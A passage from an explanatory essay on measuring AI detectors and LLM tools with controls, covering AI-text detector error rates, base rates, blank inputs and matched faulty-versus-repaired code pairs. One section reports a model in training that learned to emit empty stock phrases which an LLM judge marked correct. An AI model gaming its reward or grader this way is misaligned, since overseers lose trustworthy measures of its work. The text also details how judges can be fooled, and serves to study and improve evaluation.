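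That last result for GPTZero depends on a handful of passages. A cap of 0.5% allows nine errors in 1,992 passages, and GPTZero made 14. Those 14 apparently scored as high as the AI text, so the only threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them flagged nothing at all. At a cap of 1%, which allows 19 errors, GPTZero missed at most 3% of AI passages from any model. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.4% to 1.2%, so the experiment cannot establish whether its true rate meets the 0.5% cap.

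The strictest cap in the study, 0.01%, is too strict for the sample to test. One error in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, and Pangram made one at that setting. Even with no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15%. Choosing a threshold and measuring the error rate on the same passages also makes the detector look more accurate than it is, because the threshold is fitted to chance features of that sample. An institution that adopts a cap should set the threshold on one batch of human texts and measure the error rate on another.

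A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the length of the text. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* reports that all three commercial detectors had false-positive rates below 1%. That is true of the whole collection, but half of it is novel excerpts averaging nearly 1,000 words. Pangram's rate was 2.5% and GPTZero's 3.3% on restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words. Both detectors had a rate of zero on news items that short, but the fractions in the published results imply there were only about nine of them. No errors in nine trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

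### The same detector on other texts

An interval accounts for sampling error within one population of texts, but not for a change of population, which can matter far more. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used an openly available Pangram model, separate from the company's commercial product, to estimate how much of the web is AI-written. They set its threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1% on a standard collection of human English text. Then they ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when almost nothing online came from a language model. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

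A larger benchmark would not have revealed this, because web pages are a different kind of text from those in the benchmark. The false positives were concentrated on particular sites, and Visokay and colleagues think the model was reacting to page templates more than to prose. This clustering has the same effect as it does with Epoch AI's authors, so a thousand pages from one site may provide little more evidence than one page.

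Some of those early pages could have been AI-written, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 already existed, so Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of them. It flagged two pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. Two errors in 20,100 is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800 if the pages are independent. This is some of the best evidence for Pangram's advertised rate, because outside researchers drew the pages at random from the web instead of choosing tidy prose.

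The false-positive rates Pangram reports for its own detector vary by type of text. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives rates of 0.001% for news articles, 0.003% for books and 0.07% for how-to articles. The company says its detector does best on longer texts in complete sentences and worse on formulaic writing. All these rates are low, but the highest is 70 times the lowest, so an average over them would be a poor guide for a website that publishes recipes.

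Comparing studies is harder still, because the detectors change between them. Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 0.1% of Jabarian and Imas's passages at a threshold of 0.5, but 3.8% of Epoch AI's at its default setting a year later. It also missed up to 37% of ordinary AI text in the earlier study and almost none in the later one. The company may have made its detector flag text more readily, or the difference may come from the texts. GPTZero's false-positive rate fell, from 0.7% in Jabarian and Imas's study to zero on Epoch AI's 495 passages. If its rate were still 0.7%, it would have had only about a 3% chance of flagging none of 495 independent passages, so either the newer version is better or Epoch AI's passages are easier.

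### What a flag is worth

Even if the tester has measured the right rate on the right kind of text, a teacher holding a flagged essay still needs to know how likely it is that AI wrote it.

Take 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% flags 95 of those. With a false-positive rate of 4%, it also flags 36 of the 900 human essays. The teacher now has 131 flagged essays, and 36 of them, more than a quarter, are by students who did nothing wrong. The positive predictive value is 95/131, or 73%. In general:

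positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

These inputs are realistic. The 4% is roughly Originality.ai's rate on Epoch AI's passages, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents. Pangram and GPTZero made no errors, so the data give only upper bounds on their false-positive rates. If every passage counts as independent, the bound is 0.6%. At that rate, the detector wrongly flags about five essays, and the positive predictive value rises to 95%. If only the authors count as independent, the bound is 3%, the detector wrongly flags 27 essays, and the value is 78%. Both figures are worst cases, but the gap between them shows how much the assumption of independence can matter to a student.

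The base rate matters as much as the detector. This table gives the positive predictive value at a sensitivity of 95%:

| Share of essays written by AI | False-positive rate 4% | False-positive rate 0.6% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 62% | 99% |
| 10% | 73% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 96% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

When hardly anyone in a class cheats, four out of five flags from the 4% detector are false accusations, but when half the essays are AI-written, 96% of its flags are correct. The share of students who cheat can change quickly. In the course described in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Pangram flagged 42% of sampled responses in autumn 2025 and 6% the following spring. If those were the true shares of AI writing, 95% of the 4% detector's flags would have been correct in the autumn but only 60% in the spring.

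The change was even larger in university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. The detector flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, but in the 2025 cycle 56% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. Although the detector was the same throughout, any flag in the early cycles was almost certainly wrong, while most flags in 2025 were probably right.

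Each applicant had submitted at least five essays, so a detector had several chances to wrongly flag an honest applicant. With a false-positive rate of 0.6% per essay and independent errors, about 3% of honest applicants would have at least one of five essays flagged. The older applications are also a good control for the per-applicant rate, because Isley and colleagues counted flagged applicants in those cycles the same way.

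Pangram's advertised false-positive rate means that it flags one human text in ten thousand. VeryFinePrint, who tested Pangram on undigitised books, makes the common mistake of explaining this rate as the chance that a text Pangram calls AI is human. If 10% of texts were AI-written and Pangram detected 95% of them, that chance would be about one in a thousand, which is still excellent.

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (31 January 2023) announced the detector that rated the Constitution "unclear". On a "challenge set" of English texts, the detector caught 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, for a Youden's J of 0.17. Among the 1,000 essays, it would have flagged 26 of the 100 written by AI and 81 of the 900 written by people, so about three out of four flags would have been wrong.

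OpenAI had published both error rates from the start and warned against using the classifier as a primary decision-making tool. It also disclosed that the tool was weak on texts under 1,000 characters and on languages other than English. On 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch, it withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy".

### A near-zero rate and a flagged novel

Pangram has a measured false-positive rate close to zero, yet Brinsa found that it flagged a total of 44% of *Moby-Dick*. Both figures could be right, because the rate is an average over many texts and errors can cluster in a few of them. The flagged part of *Moby-Dick* is about 260 segments. If a detector made that many errors on one novel and none on 4,399 others of the same length, its rate would be 1 false flag in 10,000 segments, which would match the advertised rate.

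The existing tests cannot rule this out. VeryFinePrint's segments came from only 45 books, and none of those books had many false flags, which shows only that such books make up less than about 6% of all books. Jabarian and Imas's 1,000 excerpts from old novels are stronger evidence, since Pangram flagged none of them at thresholds of 0.5 and above. A random excerpt from a novel like Brinsa's *Moby-Dick* would trigger a flag 44% of the time. If each excerpt came from a different novel, fewer than about one novel in 150 can be like that, so the share could still be one in 4,400.

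If such novels are that rare, though, Brinsa was very unlikely to find one on his first try. That is another reason to suspect his procedure or his copy of the text, unless many other people had tried other classics and posted nothing.

To settle the matter, a tester should sample a few blocks of text from each of many novels instead of scanning a few novels whole, because extra blocks from the same book add little information when errors cluster. If Pangram would flag 44% of a novel's text, five random blocks would include at least one flagged block about 94% of the time. Five blocks of 360 words from each of 3,000 nineteenth-century novels come to 5.4 million words, which would cost roughly $300 at the Pangram prices that Jabarian and Imas reported in 2025. If Pangram flagged none of the blocks, at most about one such novel in 1,000 could produce a result like Brinsa's. Lowering that limit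 to one in 4,400 would take about 14,000 novels.

The tester would have to draw the novels at random from a catalogue and fix the detector version and the rule for cutting blocks before seeing any results. The tester should run every block twice, once alone and once inside a longer extract, because deBoer got opposite verdicts on the same words that way. A verified copy of *Moby-Dick* should go through the same procedure. If it again comes out near 44% while the other novels are clean, Brinsa and Pangram are both right, and the advertised rate doesn't predict the detector's results on Melville. If many of the other novels are flagged too, the advertised rate is wrong for old fiction. If *Moby-Dick* comes out clean, the flags came from the way Brinsa cut up the book, the copy he used or the version of Pangram he ran.

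## Controls with nothing in them to find

In VeryFinePrint's scans, AI software turned blank pages into tables. The tables must have come from the software, because nothing on a blank page suggests a table. A blank control applies the same reasoning deliberately. It contains nothing to find, so anything the AI reports finding in it must have come from the AI.

A "yes" on a blank input can only come from the model, the wording of the prompt or the answer options, so a tester can change each in turn to find the cause. When a detector flags *Moby-Dick*, by contrast, people can argue about whether something in Melville's prose set it off.

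### Measuring a lean with "N/A"

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used inputs with no content to measure how far a prompt biases a model towards one answer. They worked mainly with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. To make it classify film reviews, they showed it two labelled examples, "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive), followed by a new review with no label. Its answer was the label it gave the higher probability as the next word. When the "review" was only "N/A", each label should ideally have got 50%, but "Positive" got 61.8%.

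Their correction divides each label's probability by that label's probability on the blank. Suppose a real review scores 58% Positive and 42% Negative. Dividing gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for Positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for Negative, so the verdict changes to Negative. A review that scores 70% Positive stays Positive, at 1.13 against 0.79. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. Subtracting the blank's probabilities would move it to the same place, but with three or more labels the two methods can disagree. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that division worked better for classification.

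The main experiments averaged the results from three blank inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder that some models use for a hidden word. The correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on a test of sorting news stories by topic, with no examples in the prompt. It made little difference where the model was already accurate. With eight example reviews in the prompt, accuracy on film reviews was 95.6% before and 95.3% after.

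A model's lean toward one answer depends on the prompt as much as on the model. GPT-3 favoured labels frequent among the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt and words common in its training data. After three positive examples and then one negative, a small GPT-3 called nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half were positive. A tester who rewrites the prompt therefore has to measure the lean again.

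Newer models still have such leans. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) found a fixed preference for "yes" or "no" in most of 29 models, though *RBCorr* (2026) reports that larger and instruction-tuned models lean less. The examples in a prompt still matter too. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an LLM judge that already leaned towards "yes" accepted far more when the examples were skewed towards acceptance, but an equal skew towards rejection had little effect. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses the three blanks from 2021 as a standard correction.

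### Judges that accept an empty answer

In 2025 a group led by a different Zhao came across a blank control by accident while training a model to solve problems (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The model was rewarded when an LLM judge said its response matched a reference answer. Partway through training, it stopped solving the problems and began to produce only stock phrases that introduced a solution, with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

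The group then ran a systematic test. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and a response that contained no solution. The instructions told general-purpose judges to answer NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was a false positive. The plainest of the ten responses was a single blank space. This table shows how often six judges, all from 2025 or earlier, accepted it:

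| Judge | School arithmetic | High-school maths | Olympiad problems | Mixed subjects | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 29% | 4% | 9% | 26% |
| o1 | 17% | 9% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 58% | 56% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 92% | 95% | 77% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 70% | 18% | 50% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 24% | 3% | 10% | 17% |

The smallest of the five question sets has 933 items, so sampling error is about three percentage points at most. The differences between sets are much larger. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the blank on essentially all of the 6,000 mixed-subject questions but accepted it on more than half of the high-school maths problems.

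A blank response has no content to explain why a judge accepts it, so the cause may be in the prompt. Zhao, Liu and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for a blank space fell from 89% to zero on school arithmetic and from 70% to 0.9% on high-school maths, but only from 57% to 51% on general reasoning. They tested this change on two Qwen models, and they warn that judges often need the question to decide whether two open-ended answers mean the same thing.

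They suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the one they were given. They had occasionally seen Claude do this. This would explain why removing the question helps, but it doesn't fit all the results in the table. If Claude Sonnet 4 accepted blanks because it had solved the problems, it should have accepted most on school arithmetic, the easiest set, but it accepted only 15% there. Llama-3-70B accepted 95% on olympiad problems, far more than it could have solved.

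Telling the judge to reason before answering, and taking the majority of five verdicts, did not reliably reduce acceptance of the blank space. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 50% to 5% on mixed subjects, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 14% to 91% on school arithmetic.

Retraining worked better. Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, which they labelled NO because the sentences stopped before solving anything. Across all ten empty responses and five question sets, the model's average false-positive rate fell from 12.6% to 0.1%. Most of that improvement came from the graded answers, since a version trained on those alone averaged 1.1%. The opening sentences helped more in the worst case, cutting the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

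Extra negatives could also have taught the judge to reject good answers, so the researchers compared its verdicts on real answers with those of human graders. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The retrained judge scored 0.90, the same as GPT-4o. This comparison is necessary because a poor judge can also have a low false-positive rate. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest rate on empty responses of any unmodified model in its family, but its kappa was 0.10, which makes it nearly useless as a judge.

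### Invented idioms

In April 2025, members of the public ran their own blank controls on Google's AI Overviews, the automated answers that appear above search results. They searched for the meanings of made-up idioms. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports the best-known example, "You can't lick a badger twice", which was explained as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time. The programmer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got an AI Overview with the explanation that even a well-intentioned person can't stop a large, destructive event.

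Willison knew his phrase was not a saying because he had just invented it. Google's own search results also suggested that such phrases were not sayings. Android Authority got similar explanations for its own phrases and noticed that the same results page reported no matches for the exact wording.

Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, offered a "partial defense" of some of these answers. The defense has some merit, because a user who asks about an invented idiom may want a plausible interpretation even though there is no established meaning to find. There is no established saying about licking badgers, but the words have meanings, and "you can't fool someone twice" is a reasonable guess at what a speaker would intend. The mistake is presenting that guess as the accepted meaning of an existing saying.

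The wording of the search encourages this, since adding "meaning" to a phrase presupposes that the phrase has one. Hasan and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps showing that language models tend to accept false presuppositions. A tester could test how much the wording contributes by asking "Is this an established saying?" about the same phrases.

The viral examples, like shared screenshots of detector errors, don't provide an error rate. A proper test would mix a few hundred invented phrases with an equal number of obscure but genuine proverbs, which would serve as known-positive controls, and count how often the AI presents each kind as an established saying.

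### Asking about a thought that nobody planted

In 2025 Anthropic used blank controls to test whether its Claude models can report on their own internal states. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations when it was asked to "Tell me about" a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. Lindsey injected the concept by adding this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. In the blank controls, Lindsey injected nothing.

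A model that has read many descriptions of inner life could easily report a strange thought when nothing had been injected, so the control trials were essential. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 control trials, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of injection trials.

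The clean record depended on both the wording of the question and the model's training. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 the vaguer "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes 20% of the time with nothing injected. Some unreleased Claude variants, trained to avoid refusing requests, often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, did too.

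*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same pattern in open models. The base version of Google's Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. Without the controls, the 40% would have looked impressive. The fully trained version made no false reports with the original prompt.

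The study traced the absence of false reports partly to internal features that produce "No" by default. An injection has to suppress these features, so they also make injections harder to detect. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse, false reports rose from zero to 7.3%, but detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, raising Youden's J from 0.11 to 0.57. The altered model is worse if judged by blanks alone, but it is much better at distinguishing blanks from trials with an injection.

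Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injection can push a model toward "YES" even on unrelated questions, a problem that no-injection trials cannot reveal. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Claude, and measured the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "YES" to that of "NO". With no injection it was −3.96, so "NO" was about 50 times as likely. The strongest injection in the earliest layer raised it by 3.19, and after they subtracted the no-injection value, the model appeared to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injection raised it by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

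The injection was making the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Trials without an injection can't detect this effect, so the tester also needs trials that include the injection but ask a different question whose answer is certainly no. Lindsey had run such trials on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers, so the criticism doesn't automatically extend to Claude.

The choice of question for these trials also matters. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), easy questions alone would have made the effect of injection on these trials look negligible. Injection moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions that the model always answered correctly, but by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions, which it often got wrong. The largest shift on questions about injection was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the shift was larger on the confusing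 questions.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked Qwen3-235B absurd questions. Without injection, it made no false reports in 30 trials, too few to rule out a true rate of 10%. With one fairly strong injection, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it said yes to either question, so they conclude that some real detection remains. They think the model detects that something is wrong without detecting what. When it named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time.

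Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even this much is detection of an injection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B rarely made false reports on ordinary control trials, but they frequently labelled these odd prompts as injections. Given a third option for manipulation through the text, the models still couldn't tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything unusual. Ordinary control trials couldn't have shown this, because they contain nothing unusual.

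### Forced answers and unrealistic inputs

Some blank inputs have no correct answer. "N/A" is neither a positive nor a negative review, so a classifier forced to choose isn't wrong to pick "Positive". Zhao, Wallace and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring probabilities instead of counting verdicts. Their correction still assumes that a blank should get the same probability for every label, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. But if 90% of a site's reviews are positive, "positive" is a sensible guess about a review that nobody can read.

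The objection is weaker in the other cases. The judges and the Claude models could give the correct answer, "no", and AI Overviews could write any answer. Adding a suitable option doesn't always solve the problem, since the Chinese models tested on neutral ironic texts still wrongly flagged most cases when "benign" was an option.

Blanks also differ from the inputs people normally give these tools, and from each other. In one test on film reviews, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues' correction raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.2% with "N/A" as the blank, to 79.3% with a string of random letters, and to only 69.1% with the word "the". A model's bias may also vary by subject, which a blank with no subject can't reveal. Fei and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by using random words from the kind of text under study.

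Judges can perform very differently on blanks and real answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space as the solution to 89% of school arithmetic problems, but its verdicts were 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a human-checked collection of answers for testing judges. Its acceptance rate on blanks therefore doesn't estimate its error rate on ordinary answers, which could reasonably matter more to someone grading sincere attempts.

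That changes when a model is trained to satisfy the judge, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards. By the end of Zhao, Liu and colleagues' failed training run, 94% of the model's responses were the same empty phrase.

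## Controls that differ from a true positive by one change

A matched control differs from a true positive only in the feature that should determine the judgment, as when Robert Wood substituted a wooden block for a steel file. An empty answer is not a matched control because it has almost nothing in common with a correct one.

Matched controls are a stricter test than easy negatives, because a tool can reject easy negatives without detecting what it is supposed to detect. For example, a program might flag every function that copies data from the network into a fixed amount of memory, which is dangerous only if nothing first checks that the data will fit. A tester gives the program 100 functions that lack the check and 100 that only add numbers. It flags all of the first group and none of the second, so its Youden's J is 1. The tester then replaces the addition functions with repaired versions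 of the 100 faulty ones, each with the check added. The program flags all of these too, because they still copy network data, and J drops to 0.

Programmers create a matched control whenever they repair a security flaw, because the project's records keep the code from before and after.

### The repaired FreeBSD function

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organisations. The results it publicised included a 17-year-old security flaw that the model had found in FreeBSD. AISLE, a security company, questioned whether such discoveries required such an exclusive model. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight of the small or cheap models tested had found the same flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These models had an easier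 task than Mythos, because AISLE gave them the faulty function and told them where its data came from.

The function copies data from the network into a space with 96 bytes left and doesn't check that the data will fit. The repair adds a check that rejects anything longer. Chase Brower gave the repaired function to GPT-OSS-20b, the 11-cent model, and pointed out on X that the model still reported a vulnerability.

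Fort called this "a very fair test" in an update on 9 April, and ran six of the eight models three times on each version. The models flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Sensitivity was therefore 100% and the false-positive rate was 67%, which gives a J of 0.33.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged both versions every time, so their verdicts didn't show whether the function had been repaired. GPT-OSS-120b got all six runs right. Fort describes it as perfectly reliable in these runs, but a model that wrongly flagged the repaired function 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting all three runs on that version right. Every run used the same function, so the 12 in 18 result does not estimate how often these models flag repaired code in general.

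The most common argument for the false alarms was the mistaken claim that the length of the data could be negative. According to this argument, a length of −1 would pass the check because it is less than 96, and the program might then misread it as a huge number when copying. Some C programs do have bugs of this kind, but FreeBSD stores this length in a form that has no negative values. Even if it didn't, C would convert the −1 to that form before the comparison, making it 4,294,967,295, and the check would reject it. The first fact is in a separate file that the models may not have seen, but the second follows from the repaired line and the rules of C.

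Critics thought this badly weakened AISLE's original claim. Fort had written that every model "gets" the flaw and that finding it was "commoditized", but half of the retested models, including the cheapest, would have given the same answer if there had been nothing to find. In AISLE's defence, the models had identified the check missing from the faulty code, and most had correctly worked out how much room was left. But most of them also gave a new reason for the same verdict when the check was present, so a correct explanation of the faulty code is weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed.

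### AISLE's reply

Fort replied that the false alarms showed why the system around the model is essential. A model that flags repaired code "would drown maintainers in noise", so other steps have to filter its findings. This fit Fort's original argument that the system matters more than the model, though AISLE's business is building such systems.

The same pair of functions can test the reply. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner in which a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and reviews each finding over several rounds before an arbiter model decides. AISLE ran the scanner three times on each version with six models, three of them from the first test. The table shows how many runs produced a flag.

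| Model | Function alone, faulty | Function alone, repaired | With filter, faulty | With filter, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – | – |
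| GPT-5.4 nano | – | – | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | – | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

J doubled from 0.33 to 0.67, but the whole improvement came from the change of models. The three models used in both tests flagged faulty code nine times and repaired code four times in the first test, then six times and once in the second, so their J stayed at 0.56. The filter made them flag both versions less often but didn't make them better at telling the two apart. However, nine runs per version are very few, and the second task was harder because the scanner had to search a whole file of 1,653 lines.

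An independent test suggests that filtering can work but that AISLE's filter was too weak. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner with two models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the faulty one. When the scanner used Gemma 4 31B, the filter let through 30 findings. Only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the known flaw. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the flagged code cut the 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar ran that step on the known flaw five times, it kept the flaw every time.

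clearbluejar also gave the faulty and repaired versions to five local models without hints (two were the same model in different settings). Four told the versions apart, including GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed all three times in AISLE's test. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, flagged the repaired version once and then cleared it in six reruns. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from AISLE's prompt, which Fort thinks had "coaxed" the models into looking for vulnerabilities.

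### A harmless database query

AISLE had also tested more than 25 models on a short Java program from a public benchmark by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The program puts three items in a list: the word "safe", whatever the user typed, and the word "moresafe". It deletes the first item, then puts the second of the remaining two in a database query. That item is always "moresafe", so the user's text never reaches the database. If it did, users could insert their own commands into the query, a common flaw called SQL injection.

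Many large models wrongly labeled the program dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misidentified the second item as the user's text. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, all three GPT-4.1 models and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4 also failed. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed, as did DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISLE first ran the test in May 2025, and some newer models did better. Of 13 Anthropic models, eight failed, four gave partly correct or borderline answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed outright. Fort also counts Sonnet 4.6 as passing, although it opened with a warning of "critical" SQL injection despite tracing the list correctly.

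Sonnet 4.6's answer may partly reflect an ambiguous question. The program is safe only by accident, and according to o3's answer, "one refactor" would make it vulnerable. A reviewer could reasonably warn a programmer about that, but the claim that the user's text reaches the database is wrong.

AISLE reports no results for a faulty version of this program, so a model could have passed by calling everything safe. A faulty version would be easy to make, because taking the first remaining item instead of the second would put the user's text in the query. The FreeBSD results show why one control is not enough. GPT-OSS-20b passed the database test but flagged the repaired FreeBSD function every time, while GPT-OSS-120b failed the database test but never flagged the repaired function.

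### Youden's J on paired code

Studies with hundreds of pairs give a better idea of how general the problem is. Rajan (2026), in *MultiVer*, built a detector from four specialised agents and flagged a piece of code if either the security agent or the correctness agent raised a concern. It caught 82 of 100 vulnerable Python samples, a slightly higher share than a GPT-3.5 model with special training for the task had caught in an earlier study. It also flagged 86 of 102 fixed samples. Youden's J is:

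82/100 + 16/102 − 1 = 0.82 + 0.157 − 1 ≈ −0.02

The 95% interval, treating the samples as independent, runs from about −0.13 to 0.08, so the result is consistent with a detector that cannot tell faulty code from fixed code. Of the detector's 168 flags, 82 (48.8%) were correct, compared with the 49.5% expected from picking samples at random.

Rajan defended the trade-off by arguing that a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. That argument works if flagged code is more likely to be faulty than unflagged code. In this test it was not, so a reviewer with limited time would have done as well by choosing samples at random. In the earlier study, GPT-4 caught only 33% of the flaws, which made it look far worse, but 65.8% of its flags were correct. On an evenly split test set, those figures mean that it flagged about 17% of the fixed samples, for a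 J of 0.16.

Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 for the security company ZeroPath on 435 pairs of C functions from real projects. Walker asked the model to list the flaws in each function and varied the evidence it had to give. The table compares the results with those of three versions of Rajan's detector, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different code.

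| Detector | Flagged faulty code | Flagged repaired code | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVer | 82% | 84% | −0.02 |
| MultiVer without retrieved examples | 92% | 94% | −0.02 |
| MultiVer with weighted votes | 38% | 35% | 0.02 |
| Opus 4.6, no evidence required | 63% | 52% | 0.11 |
| Opus 4.6, limited evidence | 52% | 37% | 0.16 |
| Opus 4.6, extensive evidence | 55% | 38% | 0.17 |
| Opus 4.6, extensive evidence and a checking agent | 57% | 43% | 0.14 |

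Changing MultiVer's settings raised its sensitivity from 38% to 92%, but its false-positive rate rose too, so J (sensitivity minus false-positive rate) stayed near zero. Requiring Opus 4.6 to give evidence helped, mainly by reducing false positives.

Many of these studies also report a pair score, the share of pairs in which the tool flags the faulty version and clears the repaired one. Tossing a coin for each version gives 25%. Opus 4.6 scored between 13.6% and 23.2%, and GPT-4 scored 12.94% in 2024, which Walker calls worse than flipping a coin. That is true of the score but misleading about the information in the verdicts. If a tool gives both versions of a pair the same verdict, the pair adds equally to its sensitivity and its false-positive rate, and has no effect on J. This leaves a simple formula:

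J = share of pairs right − share of pairs exactly backwards

Flipping a coin would get 25% of pairs right and 25% backwards, for a J of zero. With the checking agent, Opus 4.6 got 23.2% right and, based on its J of 0.14, about 9% backwards. It gave the same verdict on both versions of most pairs, but when its verdicts differed, they were right more than twice as often as they were backwards.

Models often give the same verdict to both versions because both contain the risky operation. Rajan attributes MultiVer's false alarms to this. But models can usually detect the added check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had a DeepSeek model audit 30 pairs, and it got 10 right. Its statements about individual pieces of code were almost always correct, and its errors were in judging what those pieces meant together. In their main experiment, they added notes falsely claiming that the repaired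 code lacked its new check. The notes never significantly reduced accuracy and often increased it, because the models searched for the check and found it.

Developers can also train detectors on matched pairs. *PatchCon* (2026) gives repaired functions extra weight as difficult negatives, and measures whether the detector scores the faulty version higher than its repaired twin. A detector that scores the faulty version 0.9 and the repaired one 0.8 ranks the pair correctly, even though a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. But ranking a pair is easier than judging a single function. Repairs often add a line, so a detector could beat chance by always choosing the shorter version as faulty.

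### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A model can get a pair right for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked the explanations that ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, gave for the faulty and repaired versions of 114 real flaws. GPT-5 compared each explanation with a description of the true cause. Experts who read 400 of the explanations agreed with GPT-5 about 95% of the time.

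Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong explanation. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and called the line with the real flaw "good practice". Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the faulty functions but correctly explained the flaw in fewer than 10%. Even the best models reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs.

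### Other flaws in repaired code
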